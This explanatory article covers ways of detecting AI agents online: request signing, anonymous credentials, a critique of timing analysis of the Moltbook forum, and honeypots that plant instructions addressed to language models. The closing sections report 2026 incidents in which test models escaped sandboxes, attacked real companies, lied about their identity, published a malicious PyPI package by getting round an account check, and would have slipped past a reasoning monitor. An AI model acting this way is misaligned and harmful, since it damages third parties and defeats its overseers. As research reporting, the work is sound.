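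Several large companies have adopted the standard for signing requests. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business AWS and Cloudflare as companies that sign requests from their platforms, and Fayolle and colleagues found signatures on ChatGPT Agent's visits. But Wang and colleagues name Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern as agents that don't use the standard. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT Agent and Atlas, so a company that supports the standard may not use it for every product. There appears to be no published count of how much agent traffic is signed.

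A separate IETF draft, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), would let operators show that their bot follows certain rules without revealing whose it is. A site could then limit how many requests each bot makes, but it couldn't ban a particular bot or review its past behaviour, because both require knowing which bot it is.

### Credentials that prove someone is human

Researchers have also proposed personhood credentials, which would identify people instead of programs. An organisation such as a government office would check that someone is a real person and issue one credential, which the holder could show to websites without giving a name. If X required a different person's credential for every account, Megan's firm would need to borrow or steal forty-one of them, and a better language model wouldn't reduce that number. But the credential would show only that a person had obtained it,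 and an agent could still operate the account once the holder had logged in.

Privacy Pass, a system already in use, shows only that a visitor passed a check such as a CAPTCHA. A visitor who passes receives a batch of digital tokens, which their browser can later use on other sites. Those sites can confirm that a token is genuine but can't trace it back to the visitor who received it. Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day, mainly for services that hide their users' network addresses. But passing a CAPTCHA is now poor evidence that a person was present. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) states that bots solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than humans do.

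Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, rely on proof from the manufacturer that the visitor has an approved device, but an agent can run on one too. Mozilla objects that if many sites required such tokens, a few manufacturers would decide which hardware and software people could use on the web.

PACT, which Mozilla began sketching with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others in May 2026, would accept more kinds of evidence. A company that already knows a user, such as a VPN provider with a paying subscriber, would issue an endorsement. The user's browser would exchange the endorsement on another site for a credential that contains a hidden counter. The site could raise the counter after good behaviour and lower it after bad, but would learn only whether the visitor was still within the limit, not who they were or which company had vouched for them. Mozilla says many details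 still need work, including a full analysis of privacy and security.

This design is aimed at programs that make huge numbers of requests. If a site allows each credential 1,000 pages a day, a scraper that wants a million pages a day needs 1,000 credentials, each tied to something scarce such as a subscription or phone number. Megan and her forty colleagues each post about ten times a day, well within any limit real users would tolerate. The firm already has to obtain an email address or phone number for every account. Mozilla also expects agents to carry their users' credentials, so a site couldn't tell from a valid credential whether a person or an agent was using it.

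### Agents that don't identify themselves

Both approaches depend on the visitor's cooperation. Most requests, including those from people, carry no signature, and Meunier and Major state that a site learns nothing about the sender from its absence. The lack of a credential would be equally uninformative unless nearly everyone had one. A site could refuse all visitors without a credential, but that would still admit agents that have their user's credential, and it would exclude people who can't get one or don't want one. Cloudflare warns that requiring an approved device would shut out people with older hardware, and that requiring an Apple or Google account would shut out users of less common systems.

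Signatures can still help indirectly, by ruling out agents that identify themselves. Suppose 900 people and 100 agents visit a site, and 20 of the agents are disguised as people. A behavioural detector that catches 95% of agents with a false positive rate of 1% flags 95 agents and nine people, so only 19 of its 104 flags, or 18%, are on disguised agents. If the other 80 agents sign their requests, the site can set them aside. The detector then flags 28 visitors, of which 19, or 68%, are disguised agents. This assumes that disguised agents are as easy to catch as the others, which will stop being true once their operators make them type more like people.

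## Telling autonomous agents from people using AI

A website may recognise that an agent is operating Megan Doyle's account and still not know who decided what she posts. If an employee of the firm dictates a complaint word for word and the agent publishes it, a perfect detector of machine text will correctly label the post as human. If the employee only asks for something angry about the July bills, the detector will flag the post, just as it would if the agent had picked the subject by itself. The agent's typing and scrolling look the same in all three cases. A real nurse might also let an agent answer her messages, and it might join an argument in her name while she is working on a ward. Her account would be genuine, but she would not have decided to post.

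An agent's own statements don't settle whether it acts autonomously or a person directs it. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes Tom, an agent that wrote Wikipedia articles until the site blocked it. By Tom's account, editors asked whether a human was behind the edits and, if so, who. Tom admitted that it was a bot but insisted that it had chosen the articles, a claim its owner could have told it to make.

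### Moltbook and the coefficient of variation

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum meant only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and posted manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts how people soon questioned who was posting. Security researchers found that anyone could access the site's database, which showed that about 17,000 human accounts ran the claimed 1.5 million agents. Journalists at 404 Media found that people could also use the database to post as any agent.

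Li tried to use timing to separate posts that people had told agents to make from posts the agents made on their own. Moltbook's agents mostly ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that wakes an agent at set intervals. Each time, the agent reads the forum and decides whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while a person might tell an agent to post at any moment.

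The coefficient of variation, or CoV, measures how even the intervals are. It is the standard deviation *σ* of the gaps between an account's posts, divided by their mean *μ*:

CoV = *σ*/*μ*.

An account that leaves gaps of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours between posts has a mean gap of 4 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.07 hours. Its coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about 0.02. Another account leaves gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 23 hours. Its mean is 6 hours, its standard deviation is 9.8 hours and its CoV is 1.64. An account that posts at completely random moments, at a steady average rate, has a CoV of about 1.

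Li collected 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks and classified the 9,838 authors who had posted at least five times. Li counts the 15.3% with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a CoV above 1.0 as under human influence. The remaining 29.9% fell in between. More than four-fifths of all authors had posted too rarely to classify.

Li then looked for signs of human involvement in the posts, such as promotional language or phrases announcing a finished task. These signs were not significantly associated with timing (P = 0.20, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about one time in five). The type of Twitter account the agent's owner had was not significantly associated with timing either. Li concludes that each measure captures a different side of human involvement, but it is just as possible that some of them don't measure it at all.

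Li also concludes that people were behind most of Moltbook's viral themes, partly because no theme began with an account with regular timing. But Li could classify the timing of only four of the six accounts that started them. If 15.3% of accounts are regular, four accounts picked at random will include no regular one about half the time.

### The shutdown as a test

Li had no accounts whose operators were known, so the main check on the method came from an unplanned outage. After the database leak, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours by Li's count and cancelled every agent's login token. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li compares this with 36.9% of accounts overall, although the share in the main result is 54.8%. Li infers that agents with a person at hand came back first, and takes this as confirmation that irregular timing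 is a sign of human control.

But every owner had to log in again, including those whose agents ran by themselves. The order in which they returned shows how closely they were watching the site. An enthusiast who logged in within minutes and then left the agent alone for a week would return as early as someone who dictated every post.

Li also gives an explanation that contradicts this one. The share of regular accounts peaked at 47.9% between 3 and 6 February, which Li attributes to scheduled agents that needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people did. If the reset cancelled every token, no agent could have resumed without reconfiguration.

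The shutdown may even have produced the pattern that Li used it to test, because any account that posted both before and after it has one very long gap between posts. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours except during the shutdown, leaving 60 gaps of four hours and one of 44. The mean gap is 4.66 hours and the standard deviation is 5.08, so the CoV is 1.09, and Li's method would classify the agent as under human influence. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second, but not the gap left by the shutdown. Accounts that returned within six hours had probably posted before the shutdown, so many of them may look irregular only because of that gap.

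The dates of the shutdown are also unclear. Li gives start and end times about 68 hours apart, and Li's data include comments from 2 February, when the site should have been offline. Li prepared the paper in under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools, and warns that it may contain errors.

### Automated accounts with irregular timing

In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) followed Moltbook for 40 days and examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting at the end. Ninety-nine had a CoV of 0.7 or more, which they class as irregular, although no person could have operated these agents by hand. The busiest took 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. The agents worked in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, which gives a high CoV. The researchers counted comments as well as posts, while Li counted only posts, so some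 of the same agents might look regular by Li's measure. Even so, irregular timing is poor evidence that a person is operating an account.

Agents can also go off schedule for ordinary reasons. Lewis mentions replies that wake an agent early, rate limits that force it to retry later, a laptop that shuts down, and an owner who runs out of tokens.

An agent that never misses a check may simply choose not to post. Li describes agents that check Moltbook every four hours or more, but Zerhoudi and colleagues quote instructions to check every 30 minutes. If an agent checks at exactly even intervals and posts with probability *p* each time, independently of what it did before, its CoV is

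√(1 − *p*).

An agent that posts on one check in ten has a CoV of 0.95, about the same as completely random posting. To get below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its checks. Li's threshold for autonomy may mostly pick out agents that post on almost every check.

Regular timing is better evidence, but only that the posting is automated. As Lewis argues, nobody is likely to post exactly on the hour and half-hour, day and night, for a week. But Megan's operators, like anyone else, could write a week's posts on Sunday and schedule them, or set a program to send an agent the same instruction every four hours.

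Li's own data also include comments that were automated but not autonomous. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments Li collected in the first ten days, nearly all of them on 5 February. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes the accounts to one person, who decided to flood the site and used a script to publish the comments.

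Lewis looks for posting speeds that no typist could reach. An agent called eudaemon_0 posted comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. This rules out someone typing them into the site one after the other, but not someone who gave the agent a list of points to make. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, are more cautious about the accounts they studied in April and May. The busiest account posted about every 3.4 minutes for 15 days, which they treat as evidence of automation. But they don't label individual accounts as bots, and they say they can't verify that every account is non-human.

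A proper test needs accounts whose history the researchers know. They could run several hundred agents, give half of them orders by hand at irregular times, and check whether they can identify that half from timing alone. Li recommends experiments of this kind.

### Honeypots for agents

Researchers studying a forum can only watch what its accounts do, but someone who controls a server can test its visitors. A honeypot is a deliberately vulnerable computer that attracts attackers and records what they do. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) built one that could tell language models from both ordinary attack programs and people. They planted messages addressed to a language model in the text an attacker sees after logging in. In one message, they asked the model to enter a made-up command, "cat8193", before continuing with its task. They then asked any visitor that obeyed for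 a poem about its original purpose on the server, which might reveal its instructions.

An ordinary attack program can't understand such a message, but a person can and might play along, so the researchers also measured how quickly the visitor answered. Their own test agents, which used GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Speed alone would not have distinguished the agents, because most ordinary bots were just as fast.

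In about three months the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts to attack it and eight possible AI agents, roughly one per million attempts. One visitor obeyed the planted message but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so the researchers suspected it was a person. The honeypot would also have missed any agent that ignored the message. The count dates from the winter of 2024–25, so it shows little about attacks today.

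Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found in *Say Shibboleth* that planted instructions are no longer reliable against the best models, such as Claude Opus 5, which also take them as a sign that the server is hostile. Their honeypots instead ask for information that a real service might require. One poses as a system that holds passwords for electrical substations. To get the passwords, a visitor has to name the language model it uses and write several entries for a log of planned changes.

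Agents gave at least one false name, usually that of an older model, in 32% of test runs, and 13 of the 15 models tested claimed at some point to be a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The researchers therefore ignore a list of commonly borrowed names and accept the first plausible name that remains. This identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for accepting the first name given. When no plausible name remains, they compare the style of the log entries with samples from known models. The combined method was right in 90% to 92% of runs on two of the traps.

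Other traps identify the harness. Hermes Agent, for example, shortens anything that looks like a password before the model reads it, keeping the first six and last four characters. If the honeypot hands out a fake password and the visitor tries to log in with the shortened version, the visitor is probably using Hermes Agent or something similar. Another trap never answers a request and records how long the harness waits before giving up. With such tests, the researchers correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs.

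Pasquini and colleagues rate a trap by the average total variation distance between what different agents enter. An observer waiting for Megan's next post can't increase that distance, but a honeypot's designer can, by trying many questions and keeping those that agents answer most differently. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the text still helped to identify the models.

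Agents can learn to recognise the traps. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack-testing agent called Rouxii, which identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions included a list of clues and 19% of the time when they didn't. The traps also can't show whether a person chose the target, because an agent would leave much the same log entry either way.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

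*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) makes one of the best-known claims about an agent's autonomy. It describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic argued that the operation's speed "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance".

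Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, it corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second". That is still too fast for someone typing each request, but slow for an ordinary vulnerability scanner. A victim who saw only the traffic therefore could not have told from its speed that a language model was behind it.

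Anthropic had much better evidence than speed because it noticed the activity in its own records of how customers used Claude, where it could also see when people had stepped in. The attackers directed each campaign by choosing the targets and making perhaps four to six important decisions, such as whether to exploit a weakness or which data to steal. In one example, Claude worked autonomously for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

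### Models under test that entered real systems

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) doesn't say who first noticed the intrusion. It notes as a difference from the OpenAI case that the victims of Anthropic's models had noticed nothing, which suggests that Hugging Face had noticed.

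OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the transcripts of 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents within two days. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

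The earliest of these attacks happened in April, yet neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected anything. Claude used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, so a victim who checked the logs might have seen nothing to distinguish it from a human hacker.

In the third incident, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried to find money to buy a number and failed. It then found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, and registered. Megan's operators have to take similar steps for each persona, and here an agent completed them without help.

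Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour, before PyPI's security systems removed it. PyPI had detected the malware, but Anthropic's account doesn't suggest that PyPI knew an AI model had uploaded the package.

A company with complete records can still overlook an attack if it doesn't search the right ones. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems in January. Anthropic found it in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

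According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

In all these tests, the developers or testers could read what the model wrote to itself as it worked, which an outsider never sees. Anthropic at first accepted Mythos 5's written statement that it believed the internet was simulated. Its investigators later reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators also tried new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning afterwards. The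 software would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the attack as a simulation.
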